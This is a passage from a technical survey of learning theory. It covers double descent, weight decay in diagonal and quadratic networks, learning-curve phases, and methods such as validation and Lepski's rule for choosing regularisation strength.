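For n much larger than d, this is the familiar σ²d/n. As n approaches d, it grows without limit.

When n is smaller than d, infinitely many lists of coefficients fit the data exactly. Ridge regression with λ shrinking to zero picks the shortest list, and its excess risk is

R = (1 − n/d)‖θ‖² + σ²n/(d − n).

The first term comes from directions the examples never cover, and the second comes from fitted noise. Both formulas hold when n and d are large. With d = 1,000, ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, they give the middle column below. The last column uses the best ridge penalty at each n.

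| n | Excess risk, λ → 0 | Excess risk, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 900 | 2.4 | 0.43 |
| 990 | 25 | 0.39 |
| 1,100 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

As n grows, the error without a penalty falls, climbs to a peak near n = d and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Belkin and colleagues described it in 2019 for a fixed data set and a growing model, and the same peak appears for a fixed model and a growing data set. Near n = d, the examples only just determine the coefficients. Some combination of the inputs hardly varies within the sample, so fitting the noise takes very large coefficients, which cause large errors on new inputs.

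The best ridge penalty in this model is λ = σ²d/(n‖θ‖²), or 250/n in the example. If the loss is summed over examples instead of averaged, the best weight is 250 at every n. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, a 2020 paper, proves that ridge regression with the best λ never gets worse with more examples in this setting. It proves a similar result as the model grows, and reports that a well-tuned squared-weight penalty also made the curves monotonic for random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

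The penalty has to be the right size, however. At n = d, the error for small λ is about σ²/(2√λ), so λ = 0.0001 still leaves an error of about 12, while the best λ, 0.25, gives 0.39.

### Weight decay on a diagonal network

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, calculated similar curves for two kinds of network whose features change during training. The first is a diagonal network, which gives each input its own pair of weights:

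f(x) = (a_1w_1x_1 + … + a_dw_dx_d)/√d.

A diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input x_i by two weights a_i and w_i and sums the results, can represent only linear functions. Weight decay acts on it as it does on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, turning the penalty on squared weights into a penalty on the sum of the |a_iw_i|. The fitted function is therefore the one that LASSO finds. LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients, and statisticians use it to pick out the few inputs that matter.

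In the target function, the coefficient of input i is random with typical size i^(-γ), where γ > 1/2. With γ = 1, the typical sizes are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The network is not given this order in advance.

The solution has a simple description. Each fitted coefficient behaves like the true one plus Gaussian noise of variance (σ² + R)/n, moved towards zero by a threshold τ and set to zero if it is smaller than τ. If Λ is the weight on the penalty for a summed loss, then

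τ = Λ√d/(n − s),

where s is the number of non-zero coefficients. When s is small compared with n, this is simply λ√d, with λ = Λ/n for the averaged loss.

The noise in each coefficient is about 1/√n. A lower threshold lets in noise from all d inputs, and a higher one discards features that the data could have revealed. The best choice is therefore τ ≈ 1/√n, which means

Λ ≈ √(n/d), or λ ≈ 1/√(nd).

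Features with i below n^(1/(2γ)) are then larger than the threshold. Each of them adds an error of about 1/n, which makes n^(-1+1/(2γ)) in total. The discarded features have squared coefficients that add up to the same order, so

excess risk ≈ n^(-1+1/(2γ)).

Once n reaches d^(2γ), all d features can be distinguished from the noise and the error becomes d/n. The first formula also omits log factors, which arise because the threshold must be slightly higher to exceed the largest of d noise values rather than a typical one.

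Defilippis and colleagues show that no method can improve on these rates by more than log factors, even if it is given the typical strength of each feature. The best method with that information is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each coefficient, and the network nearly matches it without the information. Ridge regression with one common penalty barely reduces the error until n is comparable to d. With d = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and γ = 1, it removes about 1 per cent of the initial error, while the network's error is of order 0.01.

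### The phases of the learning curve

Varying Λ in the same threshold picture gives all the phases. In the table, a penalty is strong if Λ is well above √(n/d) and weak if Λ is well below it.

| Penalty | Phase | Sample size | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Plateau | n below Λ√d | constant |
| Strong | Slow decay | from Λ√d to Λd^(γ+1/2) | (Λ√d/n)^(2−1/γ) |
| Strong | Shrinkage | from Λd^(γ+1/2) to Λ²d | (Λd/n)² |
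| Weak | Benign overfitting | n far below d | n^(-1+1/(2γ)), up to logs |
| Weak | Harmful overfitting | n closer to d | 1/log(d/n), rising with n |
| Weak | Peak | n about d | Λ^(-2/3) |
| Weak | Fast decay | n well above d | d/n |

On the plateau the threshold exceeds every coefficient and the network outputs zero. During the slow decay the threshold falls and features appear one after another. In the shrinkage phase all d features are present, but each coefficient is too small by τ, which adds dτ² to the error.

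A learning curve with a fixed Λ crosses several of these phases. If Λ is tiny, the curve goes through the four weak phases in order, with a peak near n = d. If Λ is above d^(γ−1/2), the curve goes through the three strong phases first and joins the fast decay at n = Λ²d, well beyond n ≈ d, where the peak would have been.

### A worked case

The values below are order-of-magnitude estimates for d = 100 and γ = 1, with the noise variance and log factors set to 1.

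| | n = 1,000 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Features above the noise | 30 | 60 |
| Best weight on a summed loss, Λ | 3 | 6 |
| Best weight on an averaged loss, λ | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Excess risk at the best weight | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Excess risk with almost no penalty | 0.1 | 0.03 |

With four times the data, the best regularisation weight doubles if the loss is summed and halves if it is averaged. The network also divides its output by √d, and without that factor all four weights would be ten times larger.

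Both sample sizes lie below d^(2γ) = 10,000, so choosing the right weight still matters. Once n exceeds that value, every feature is visible, and any Λ up to about √(n/d) gives an error of order d/n.

### How a badly chosen λ changes the apparent rate

The same formulas give the slope of a learning curve when λ does not follow the best schedule. The table again uses d = 100 and γ = 1.

| n | Best λ at each n | Almost no penalty | λ fixed at 0.003 | Λ fixed at 100 |
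|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the error of the tuned fit falls with a log-log slope of 1/2, and the error of the fit with almost no penalty falls with a slope of 1. The second slope is steeper because that fit starts with a higher error and catches up. Its error is never lower than the tuned fit's, so the slopes alone don't show which fit is more accurate.

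The last column is even more misleading. Its slope is 1 at first and then 2 between 100,000 and a million examples, steeper than the best possible rate anywhere in this range. The error falls this fast because the strong penalty had kept it far too high and the penalty's effect is wearing off. With a constant λ, the error instead levels off at a floor, as in the first section.

A learning-rate schedule can also distort the slope of the learning curve. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) studies a linear model on fixed random features, trained by stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples at every step. A high learning rate leaves more noise in the weights, while a low one leaves more of the target unlearned. In one case, the best constant learning rate, tuned separately for each training length, gives an error exponent of 1/3. The best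 schedule, which keeps the rate high for most of training and lowers it near the end, gives 1/2. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many steps with a constant rate and four times as many with the best schedule. In an easier case, the exponents are 0.56 for the best constant rate and 0.71 for the best schedule.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

A network that fits noisy examples exactly can still predict well. Bartlett and colleagues called this benign overfitting in a 2020 paper on linear regression. For example, we can add p irrelevant inputs, each with a tiny variance ε/p, to a regression problem with n examples. Of all the coefficients that fit the data exactly, we choose those with the smallest sum of squares. If p is much larger than n, the irrelevant parts of any two examples are almost at right angles. The fit can therefore absorb the noise of each example into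 a combination of irrelevant inputs that hardly affects its predictions for the other examples. The irrelevant part of a new input is also almost at right angles to all of these combinations, so the absorbed noise adds only about σ²n/p to the error, where σ² is the noise variance. With 1,000 examples and a million irrelevant inputs, this is a thousandth of the noise variance.

The irrelevant inputs also act on the useful coefficients like a ridge penalty with weight ε on a summed loss, so setting λ = 0 is harmless in this case. Whether this implicit penalty is the right size depends on chance.

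The diagonal network also has a hidden penalty. If Λ goes to zero while n is smaller than d, the number of non-zero coefficients s approaches n. Then n − s also goes to zero, and the threshold τ approaches a positive level that about n of the d coefficients exceed. With a million inputs and 1,000 examples, only one coefficient in a thousand is non-zero, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 times the noise.

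This threshold removes the noise much more slowly than it removes the irrelevant inputs. The remaining noise adds an error of about σ²/log(d/n), or 0.14σ² in the example, whereas the best λ would give a total error of order 0.03. At a fixed n, halving this noise error requires squaring d/n, from a thousand to a million. The noise error exceeds the error from missing features once n reaches about (log d)^((4γ−1)/(2γ−1)). For γ = 1 that is (log d)³, or about 2,600 examples when d is a million. Beyond that point, more data makes the unpenalised network worse until n reaches d.

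A λ near zero is therefore safe in this model, up to constants and logs, when n is either very small or above d^(2γ). In between, λ has to be close to 1/√(nd). Without noise, the error falls as n^(1−2γ) while n is below d. For γ = 1 this is 1/n, compared with 1/√n for noisy data. When n is above d, the noiseless fit recovers the target exactly in the limit of zero penalty. The earlier results on kernel ridge regression have the same pattern.

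### Quadratic networks

The second network that Defilippis and colleagues solve has one hidden layer of at least d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. After a constant is subtracted, the output depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix S, which is proportional to the sum of w_jw_jᵀ over the neurons. The sum of squared weights is proportional to the trace of S, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Since none of the eigenvalues is negative, weight decay is a LASSO penalty on them. It sets small eigenvalues to zero and leaves S with few non-zero ones. Statisticians call this problem low-rank matrix estimation.

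The i-th feature of the target is now a direction in the input space, with strength proportional to i^(-γ). A direction consists of d numbers, so learning one takes about d times as many examples as learning a single coefficient, and the rates are those of the diagonal network with n replaced by n/d. At the best λ the error is about (n/d)^(-1+1/(2γ)) until n reaches d^(2γ+1), and d²/n after that. With d = 100 and γ = 1, the network learns nothing from fewer than about 100 examples. The error is of order 0.1 at 10,000 examples and 0.01 at a million.

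With a weak penalty, error peaks at n = d²/4, or 2,500 examples for d = 100. Below that sample size, fitting the noise adds an error of about (n/d²)^(2/5). This added error vanishes faster than 1/log(d/n) as d grows, so overfitting is benign over a wider range than in the diagonal network. For d = 100 and all constants equal to 1, more data starts to make the fit worse at about 770 examples.

The eigenvalues of the trained S show which phase the network is in. Fitted noise produces a dense cluster of small eigenvalues, while learned features produce larger ones outside it. Features weaker than the noise stay hidden inside the cluster. The best λ is just large enough to remove the cluster, because a larger one would shrink the learned features for no gain. Earlier studies of large trained networks found that those whose weight matrices have heavy-tailed eigenvalues tend to generalise well.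 In this model, the two are linked because the heavy tail is the target's spectrum, which becomes visible once the network has learned most of the features.

### What rests on conjecture

The reductions to LASSO and to matrix estimation are exact, but the curves derived from them are not fully proved. Defilippis and colleagues rely on approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose fixed point is the minimiser of the training objective. A few equations, called state evolution, track its error. Mathematicians have proved these equations in the limit where n and d grow in proportion (n and d² for the quadratic network) with Λ fixed. The phases above require the equations to hold for all combinations of n, d and Λ, which the paper states as a conjecture.

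Similar formulas for ridge regression also began as heuristics that matched experiments, and later work proved them. The quadratic case further requires replacing the products of inputs with Gaussian matrices, and treating the target as having far fewer than d features before letting that number grow to d.

The simulations support the conjecture. Defilippis and colleagues trained both networks with d between 100 and 800, noise variance 0.5 and Λ equal to 1/d, 1 or √d. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves and had the predicted slopes in every phase. They also tested the diagonal network with d = 200 and γ = 0.75, varying Λ at several sample sizes. With 300 and 500 examples, the error was lowest near Λ = √(n/d), which is 1.2 and 1.6 respectively. With 200 examples, the error peak grew as Λ^(-2/3). With 3,000 examples, just above d^(2γ), the error was lowest at the smallest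 values of Λ and rose with Λ.

The calculations describe the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, and the simulations used an optimiser that reaches it. The assumption that training finds this minimiser is mild for these two networks, because both problems are convex when written in terms of the coefficients or of S. Deeper networks with ordinary activations have no such convex form.

### Features learned one at a time

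Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask how much any method could learn from data that a nonlinear network has generated. The outputs come from a teacher, a fixed network with k hidden neurons,

y = v_1σ(w_1·x) + … + v_kσ(w_k·x) + noise,

where σ( ) is the activation function, k is comparable to d, and the output weight v_i is proportional to i^(-γ). The learner knows everything except the directions w_i. Each direction is one feature.

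To find out whether feature i is learnable, Nguyen and Barbier set it apart and treat the uncertainty about all the others as noise. If Δ is the variance of the true noise and R the excess risk, the signal-to-noise ratio for the feature is

(n/d)·v_i²/(Δ + R).

The overlap q between the learned direction and the true one, which runs from 0 to 1, maximises

ratio × g(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Here g(q) measures how similar the outputs of two neurons are when their directions have overlap q. For the activations that Nguyen and Barbier allow, g(q) grows only as q³ near zero once the easily learned linear part is removed, while the other terms fall as −q²/2. For a slight alignment with the true direction, the fall outweighs the growth, so q stays at zero until the ratio passes a fixed threshold and then jumps to a substantial value. As n grows, the features pass the threshold one after another, strongest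 first, and the error falls in a series of steps. These jumps depend on the activation, since they occur for tanh but a single ReLU neuron has no threshold.

The number of learnable features, k_c, grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) until it reaches k. Each learned feature adds about d/n to the error, because it consists of d numbers, and for γ above 1/2 the unlearned features add no more than the learned ones do. Hence

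excess risk ≈ k_c·d/n.

This estimation error has the same form, W/n, as in the theorems on network size, but W now counts only the weights of the learnable features. While k_c is growing, the error falls as n^(-1+1/(2γ)), as it does in the quadratic network. Once k_c reaches k, at n of order k^(2γ)d, the error falls as 1/n. For teachers with two hidden layers, learning instead starts only when n is about the width of the first layer times d, and the error then falls as 1/n whatever the output weights are.

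The result gives a rule for choosing a network's width, since neurons beyond k_c fit only noise. For γ = 1, the width should double when the amount of data quadruples. Nguyen and Barbier tested the rule on networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent. The teacher had 100 neurons, 200 inputs, γ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With 40,000 examples, a student with fewer than 100 neurons predicted better than one with 100. At each sample size, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width up to a critical width, then rose.

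They also measured learning curves for students of full width, of width k_c and of the best width from a grid. Near the best width, the slopes agreed with the two predicted exponents. While features were still being added, the full-width student had a higher error than the best-width student but a steeper slope. The diagonal network with almost no penalty showed the same pattern. At large n, Adam failed to learn about 5 per cent of the weakest features, which flattened the end of the curve. The experiments do not show whether this failure reflects a limit on all efficient algorithms or only the training settings. The students had no weight decay to tune, so the experiments tested the effect of width but not of λ.

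Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic. It assumes that the combined uncertainty about the other features behaves like Gaussian noise and that each learned direction overlaps appreciably with only one true direction. The predicted errors matched those they found by sampling from the exact distribution of plausible teachers. But the sampler started with the k_c learnable features at their true values, so it could not test the prediction of k_c.

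## Choosing the regularisation strength from the data

Most of the formulas for λ so far depend on quantities that practitioners do not know, such as the smoothness of f. Statisticians call an estimator adaptive if it reaches the best rate without using these quantities. Adaptive methods test candidate fits on held-out data, compare them with one another, or use a penalty whose strength does not depend on smoothness.

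### Hold-out validation

Hold-out validation splits the n examples into n₁ for training and n₂ for validation. It then fits a network on the training part for each regularisation strength λ in a grid, computes each fit's average squared error on the validation part, and keeps the fit with the smallest validation error.

An oracle inequality compares the result with the choice of an imaginary oracle who knows f and picks the best candidate. For J candidates, *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (2026) proves that

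expected excess risk of the selected fit ≤ 3 × smallest excess risk among the candidates + C(R² + σ²)·log J/n₂,

where σ² is the noise variance, R limits the size of f and C is a fixed constant. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) obtains a factor of 2 instead of 3 for functions with values between 0 and 1.

The proof compares a candidate that has excess risk L with the best one, which has excess risk L₀. On each validation example, one subtracts the squared error of the best candidate from that of the other. The squared noise cancels, and the difference has mean L − L₀. Its variance is at most about (R² + σ²)(L + L₀), which is small when both candidates are close to f. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how far an average strays from its mean, therefore bounds the error of the comparison by (L + L₀)/2 plus a term of order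 (R² + σ²)·log J/n₂. The factor log J makes the bound hold for all J candidates at once. Since the selected candidate has the lowest validation error,

L − L₀ ≤ (L + L₀)/2 + the log J term,

and rearranging gives L ≤ 3L₀ plus twice that term.

Suppose n = 10,000, with 2,000 of these used for validation, and C(R² + σ²) = 1. Choosing among 20 values of λ then adds 0.0015 to the excess risk, about 2 per cent of the 0.072 in the earlier example with ten inputs and two derivatives. A grid with ten values for each of four settings has 10,000 candidates and still adds only 0.0046, so the obstacle is the 10,000 training runs.

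The extra error from choosing the regularisation strength by hold-out validation falls almost as fast as 1/n, so hold-out validation preserves any rate with an exponent below 1. This extra error can still matter when the target is easy to learn. For the additive model with ten inputs, the rate gives an error of about 0.000016 at a million examples, and selecting among 20 candidates with 200,000 validation examples adds 0.000015.

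Cruder arguments require much more validation data. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026), which selects two settings of a modified gradient descent, requires n₂ to be well above log J/r² to preserve an error of r. For r = 0.01, log J/r² is 10,000·log J examples, whereas the bound above requires about 100·log J. The same paper notes that the guarantee covers only the candidates the search evaluates. A search that stops early because recent candidates brought no improvement may miss better ones further along the grid.

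Selection costs more in classification. Two classifiers can disagree on many inputs while having nearly the same error rate, so the comparison stays noisy even when both are good. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter, and obtains a cost of (log J/n₂)^((1+κ)/(2+κ)), where κ is the margin exponent. With 20 candidates and the constant set to 1:

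| Validation examples | Squared loss | Classification, κ = 1 | Classification, no margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 200,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |

Choosing the regularisation strength from the data adds an error that shrinks faster with sample size than any classification rate obtained from a regression bound, so this choice does not slow those rates.

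### Spacing and range of the grid

Being off by a factor of two in λ makes the estimator only slightly worse, as in the first section's worked example, so each λ on the grid can be half the previous one. For ridge regression with s + β above 1, the best λ lies between 1 and 1/n up to constants, so the grid has to extend to smaller values as n grows. Halving from 1 to 1/n takes about 10 steps at a thousand examples and 20 at a million. If the selected λ is at either end of the grid, the grid is probably too short.

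Some methods need a much wider range of λ values. Lin and Reimherr (2025) prove in *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* that ridge regression with the Gaussian kernel, whose features are infinitely smooth, reaches Stone's rate for every smoothness m above d/2, so it does not saturate. The proof assumes a condition on the kernel's eigenfunctions that is hard to check in general. But the best λ is exp(−C·n^(2/(2m+d))), which is about 5 × 10^(-18) for d = 1, m = 2, C = 1 and 10,000 examples. A grid that stops at 1/n misses this value, and double-precision arithmetic loses so small a penalty to rounding error.

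Lin and Reimherr therefore use a grid of guesses for m, spaced about 1/log n apart. They convert each guess into a λ with the formula and choose among the resulting fits by validation. A step of 1/log n changes n^(-2m/(2m+d)) by a constant factor, about 1.25 for d = 1 near m = 1, so a finer grid would help little. The selected fit reaches Stone's rate with n replaced by n/log n.

### Refitting on all the data

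After selection, practitioners usually refit on all n examples with the chosen λ, although the oracle inequality covers only the fit on n₁ examples. The chosen λ is still close to the best one for n examples, because the best λ changes slowly with n. If it falls as n^(-0.61), as in Yang and Zhou's formula for d = 10 and α = 2, going from 0.8n to n lowers it by 13 per cent. In the first section's example, where λ falls as n^(-2/3), keeping the old value raises the error by about 0.6 per cent, while the extra data lowers it by 14 per cent. With a summed loss, keeping the same Λ lowers λ by 20 per cent, which is slightly too much but equally harmless.

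The λ chosen from a single split depends partly on how the data happened to be divided. Five-fold cross-validation uses each fifth of the data for validation in turn and averages the scores, which takes five times as much computation. In *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2026) tested 16 candidates and found that cross-validation chose too small a λ. It needed 80 fits and gave a root-mean-square test error of 0.694, against 0.677 for the best λ on the grid. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (2019) analyses another remedy, which selects a predictor on each of several splits and averages the selected predictors. For squared loss, the excess risk of an average is at most the average of the excess risks, so the oracle inequality also holds for the averaged predictor, without a refit.

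### Lepski's rule

Around 1990 Oleg Lepski proposed a rule that uses every example for fitting. It exploits a difference between the two errors in the balance. The noise error of a fit depends on the model and the noise level, so one can estimate it, whereas the error from regularisation depends on f. Weakly regularised fits differ from one another mainly because of noise. As λ grows, the fit eventually drifts away from them by more than noise can explain, and the rule stops just before that happens:

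1. Choose a grid in which each λ is twice the previous one, and fit the model at every λ on all n examples.
2. For each λ, compute a noise scale τ, which the noise error exceeds only with small probability. It falls as λ grows.
3. Accept a λ if its fit differs from every less regularised fit by at most A times the noise scale of the less regularised fit, where A is a constant of at least 4.
4. Use the largest accepted λ.

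Let λ* be the largest grid value at which the error from regularisation is still below the noise scale, and let τ* be the noise scale at λ*. Every fit with λ ≤ λ* is within twice its own noise scale of f, so any two of these fits differ by at most four times the larger of their scales. The rule therefore accepts λ* and selects a λ at least that large. The selected fit has passed the comparison with the fit at λ*, so it lies within Aτ* of that fit and within (A+2)τ* of f. With A = 4, the error is at most 6τ*, compared with 2τ* if λ* were known.

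The rule needs no validation set, but it needs a noise scale τ of roughly the right size. If τ is too large, the rule accepts almost every value of λ and oversmooths. If τ is too small, it rejects good values because of chance differences.

### A stopping rule for random features

Random features replace a kernel with M random functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies, so ridge regression has to solve for only M coefficients. Wang and colleagues adapted Lepski's rule to this method and compare only neighbouring fits. Their candidates are λ = 1/h, 1/(2h), 1/(3h) and so on, for a chosen step h, which makes them equally spaced in 1/λ. The scan starts at the smallest admissible λ, of order (log n)/n, and moves upwards. It stops when the gap between two neighbouring fits exceeds

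constant × λ × √(effective number of parameters/n),

up to log factors, and keeps the smaller λ of the two. The data determine the effective number of parameters.

If the scan stops before the best λ, the last gap between successive fits was too large to come from noise alone. The regularisation error is then already larger than the noise error, but no larger than it would be at the best λ. If the scan goes past the best λ, every gap after that point was below its threshold. These thresholds add up to about the noise error at the best λ, so the selected fit is close to the fit at the best λ.

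For s up to 2 and s + β above 1, the excess risk falls as n^(-s/(s+β)) up to log factors, the same rate as with the best λ. The theorem assumes that the grid covers the right range and that the number of features M is large enough, but the required M depends on the unknown exponents. Wang and colleagues give a value of M that is always sufficient, of order 1/λ² for the smallest λ on the grid. If the grid goes down to about 1/n, that is roughly n² features, and exact kernel ridge regression would take less computation.

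Comparing all pairs of K fits takes about K²M² operations, where M is the number of features, and comparing only neighbouring fits takes KM². Computing the fits takes KM³ either way, so the all-pairs comparisons take longer than the fitting only when there are more candidates than features. The scan can also save time by stopping before it has computed every fit.

In simulations with one input and 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the new rule predicted about as well as the all-pairs version and cross-validation, and in one of the four settings it was usually the best of the three. However, Wang and colleagues set the threshold constant separately for each experiment, and on six real data sets it ranged from 0.0008 to 0.08. In practice, users must therefore choose this constant instead of λ, and Wang and colleagues list how to choose it from the data as an open problem.

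### A separate network for each prediction

A function may be rough in one region and smooth in another, so no single regularisation strength suits the whole input space. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, train a new small network for every input x where they want a prediction, using only the k training examples nearest to x. The number of neighbours k replaces λ, since a larger k reduces noise but smooths more. Lepski's rule tries about log n values of k, each double the last, and picks the largest whose prediction at x agrees with the predictions from all smaller values tried.

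If f has smoothness α near x and the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d*, the squared error at x is about n^(-2α/(2α+d*)) up to log factors. The method does not use α or d*, and both may vary from place to place. Earlier work showed that some log factor is unavoidable when a method adapts at a single point.

The theorem assumes that α is at most 1, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance, that the network's slope stays below a fixed limit, and that training finds the exact least-squares fit. Its approximation step uses only constant functions, which the network class contains. A plain average of the outputs at the k nearest inputs would therefore achieve the same rate, so the theorem does not show that networks have an advantage.

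The constants in the theorem are also far too large to use. For a network with 16 weights, 640 neighbours and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the theoretical noise scale is about 200. Since f lies between −1 and 1, the test could never reject anything. Banerjee and Sarkar used a simple formula instead in their experiments, which gives 0.06 in the same case with 10,000 examples.

On four one-dimensional test functions with 10,000 examples, the local networks with ReLU or sigmoid activation had a lower median error than every global network. But a local network was the best method on only one function, a curve with narrow peaks. Trend filtering, which fits piecewise polynomials, was best on two, and a local linear smoother with the same selection rule was best on the fourth. With 30 inputs near a three-dimensional surface, no local network was best on any of the four functions. In the one-dimensional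 tests, the rule chose the largest k on its grid at more than half of the points, so allowing larger values might change the ranking. Each prediction takes up to seven training runs.

### A price for each active weight

Hold-out validation and Lepski's rule both need a fit for many strengths. Ohn and Kim (2020), in *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, instead propose a penalty with one λ that works for every smoothness. Each weight w adds

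λ × min(|w|/t, 1)

to the average loss, where t is a tiny threshold. Weights larger than t all cost λ, so the penalty practically counts the active weights.

The idea follows from the weight-counting bounds, in which each active weight adds about 1/n to the noise error. Ohn and Kim penalise each active weight by that amount, up to log factors, by setting λ of order (log n)^5/n. Minimising the training objective then balances approximation error against noise error and gives the right network size, even though the penalty does not depend on α.

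Their oracle inequality bounds the expected excess risk by the larger of two terms. One is twice the smallest sum of squared error and penalty over all networks in the class, and the other is of order (log n)²/n. The inequality gives Stone's rate times (log n)^6, and the corresponding rates for chains of simple functions and for functions with jumps along smooth boundaries. The network depth grows as log n, and a width of order n is always enough. Schmidt-Hieber had conjectured that a penalty of this kind would adapt.

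The prescribed λ is too large to use at ordinary sample sizes. With the constant set to 1 and a million examples, each active weight adds about 0.5 to the penalty, so the penalty on a network with more than a few weights would outweigh any improvement in fit. The threshold t must be below exp(−A(log n)²), which is about 10^(-83) at the same sample size for A = 1. In their experiments, Ohn and Kim chose both λ and t on a validation set.

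They also assume a global minimiser. Their algorithm replaces the nonconvex part of the penalty with a linear upper bound at the current weights, takes a gradient step, and sets small weights to exactly zero. An update that lowers this simpler objective also lowers the original one, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

With ten inputs and 100 or 200 examples, the penalised network had a lower error than kernel ridge regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and an ordinary network on all six test functions, though its error varied more between data sets. It kept about 20 per cent of its weights for a linear target and up to 67 per cent for a piecewise smooth one. Even 20 per cent of its weights is about 8,500, far more than the number of examples, so a noise error of W/n cannot explain its low error.

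### A λ that depends only on the noise

Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks*, choose λ based on the noise rather than the network's size. They write the network as c·g, where the scale c is non-negative and the absolute values of g's weights add up to at most 1. ReLU networks can represent the same functions in this form. The penalty applies only to the scale, so they minimise the average loss plus λc.

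How much can such a network gain by fitting noise? Taheri and colleagues define the effective noise z as the largest value, over all allowed g, of

|(2/n) Σ noise_i × g(x_i)|.

A fit with scale c can gain at most cz from the noise. If λ is at least z, the penalty λc cancels this gain in the basic inequality, and what remains is

squared error of the fit ≤ squared error of c·g + 2λc

for every competing network c·g. They therefore take λ to be a high quantile of z, a value that z exceeds with probability of, say, 1/n. It depends on the inputs and the noise distribution but not on f.

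Computing the quantile exactly would require maximising over all networks for many simulated noise samples, so Taheri and colleagues bound it. With P weights in total, λ is of order √(log P)·(log n)/√n for a fixed depth. If some network with scale c equals f at the training inputs, the error is of that order multiplied by c. Widening the network therefore raises the error bound only slightly, but the rate is only 1/2, slower than Yang and Zhou's 0.57 for ten inputs. The argument uses a non-local complexity bound, which is cruder than a local one. The constant in λ depends on the noise distribution, and the theorem assumes a global minimiser.

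Their bound also contains a factor of (2/L)^L for L hidden layers, and they suggest that error can fall with depth when everything else stays fixed. But the scale c cannot stay fixed, because when the absolute weights of L + 1 layers must add up to at most 1, the output of g is at most (L+1)^(-(L+1)) times the length of the input. For a given target, c must grow to compensate, and λc then grows at least as fast as 2^L. The extension to new inputs also leaves an excess risk of up to 1 per cent of the noise variance, however large n becomes.

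### Rate theorems and tuned networks

Validation makes the formulas for λ largely unnecessary when there is enough compute to train a network at each value on a grid. If each grid value is half the previous one, one of them always lies within a factor of two above Yang and Zhou's λ. Their proof still works there with different constants, so the rate theorem shows that the grid contains a good candidate. The oracle inequality then gives the tuned network the same rate for every α, with an additional error of order (log log n)/n.

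The oracle inequality treats the candidates as given functions, so it holds even for networks whose training stopped early or ended at a poor local minimum. By contrast, the theorems of Ohn and Kim, of Taheri and colleagues, and of Banerjee and Sarkar all assume exact minimisation. But the inequality only compares the candidates with one another, so if training fails at every λ, the selected network will be poorly trained too.

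The candidates must also be independent of the validation examples. If a researcher designs new candidates after looking at the validation scores, this condition fails, and log J no longer measures the error added by the search.

The exponents are still useful when training takes too much compute to repeat many times. If a researcher tuned λ on 10,000 examples and now has a million, an exponent of 0.61 implies that the new λ should be about 16 times smaller. If the exponent is only known to lie between 1/2 and 1, the factor lies between 10 and 100, and five values of λ, each half the previous one, cover that range.

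## Experiments on trained networks

Synthetic data give the cleanest tests of the proved rates, because the researchers know the best predictor and can measure the excess risk directly.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

*Deep Neural Newsvendor* (Han, Hu and Shen, 2023) studies a shop deciding how much perishable stock to order. Each unit of unmet demand costs b and each unsold unit costs h. Expected cost is lowest when the order is the level that demand stays below with probability b/(b+h), so a network trained to minimise average cost estimates a quantile of demand instead of its mean. Near the best order, the expected extra cost grows with the square of the error. The paper proves Stone's rate, up to log factors.

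They generated demand from three known functions of inputs spread evenly over the unit cube, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. At each n they trained networks of many widths and depths and measured the excess cost on 100,000 new examples, averaged over 100 repetitions. They kept the lowest excess cost at each n and fitted a straight line to the log of that cost against log n.

| Target | Inputs | Smoothness | Exponent in Stone's rate | Measured slope |
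|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√x | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | below 1 |
| Logistic curve of a weighted sum | 4 | unlimited | close to 1 | about 1 |
| exp(x_1 − 0.5) + 2(x_2 + x_3 − 1)² + \|x_4 − 0.5\| | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | below 1 |

Straight lines fitted the curves well, but Han, Hu and Shen acknowledge that the proved exponents are "not directly visible" in them. They attribute this to optimisation error and the worst-case nature of the bound. The second effect could be large for the square-root target, which has smoothness 1/2 only because of its behaviour at x = 0. A piecewise linear curve with N well-placed breakpoints has a squared error of about N^(-4), and balancing that against a noise error of N/n gives n^(-4/5). A slope of 0.8 on this target would therefore not be surprising, although the theorem guarantees only 0.5. Almost every theorem for noisy data is compatible with slopes below 1, so the experiment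 confirms the general pattern but not any particular exponent.

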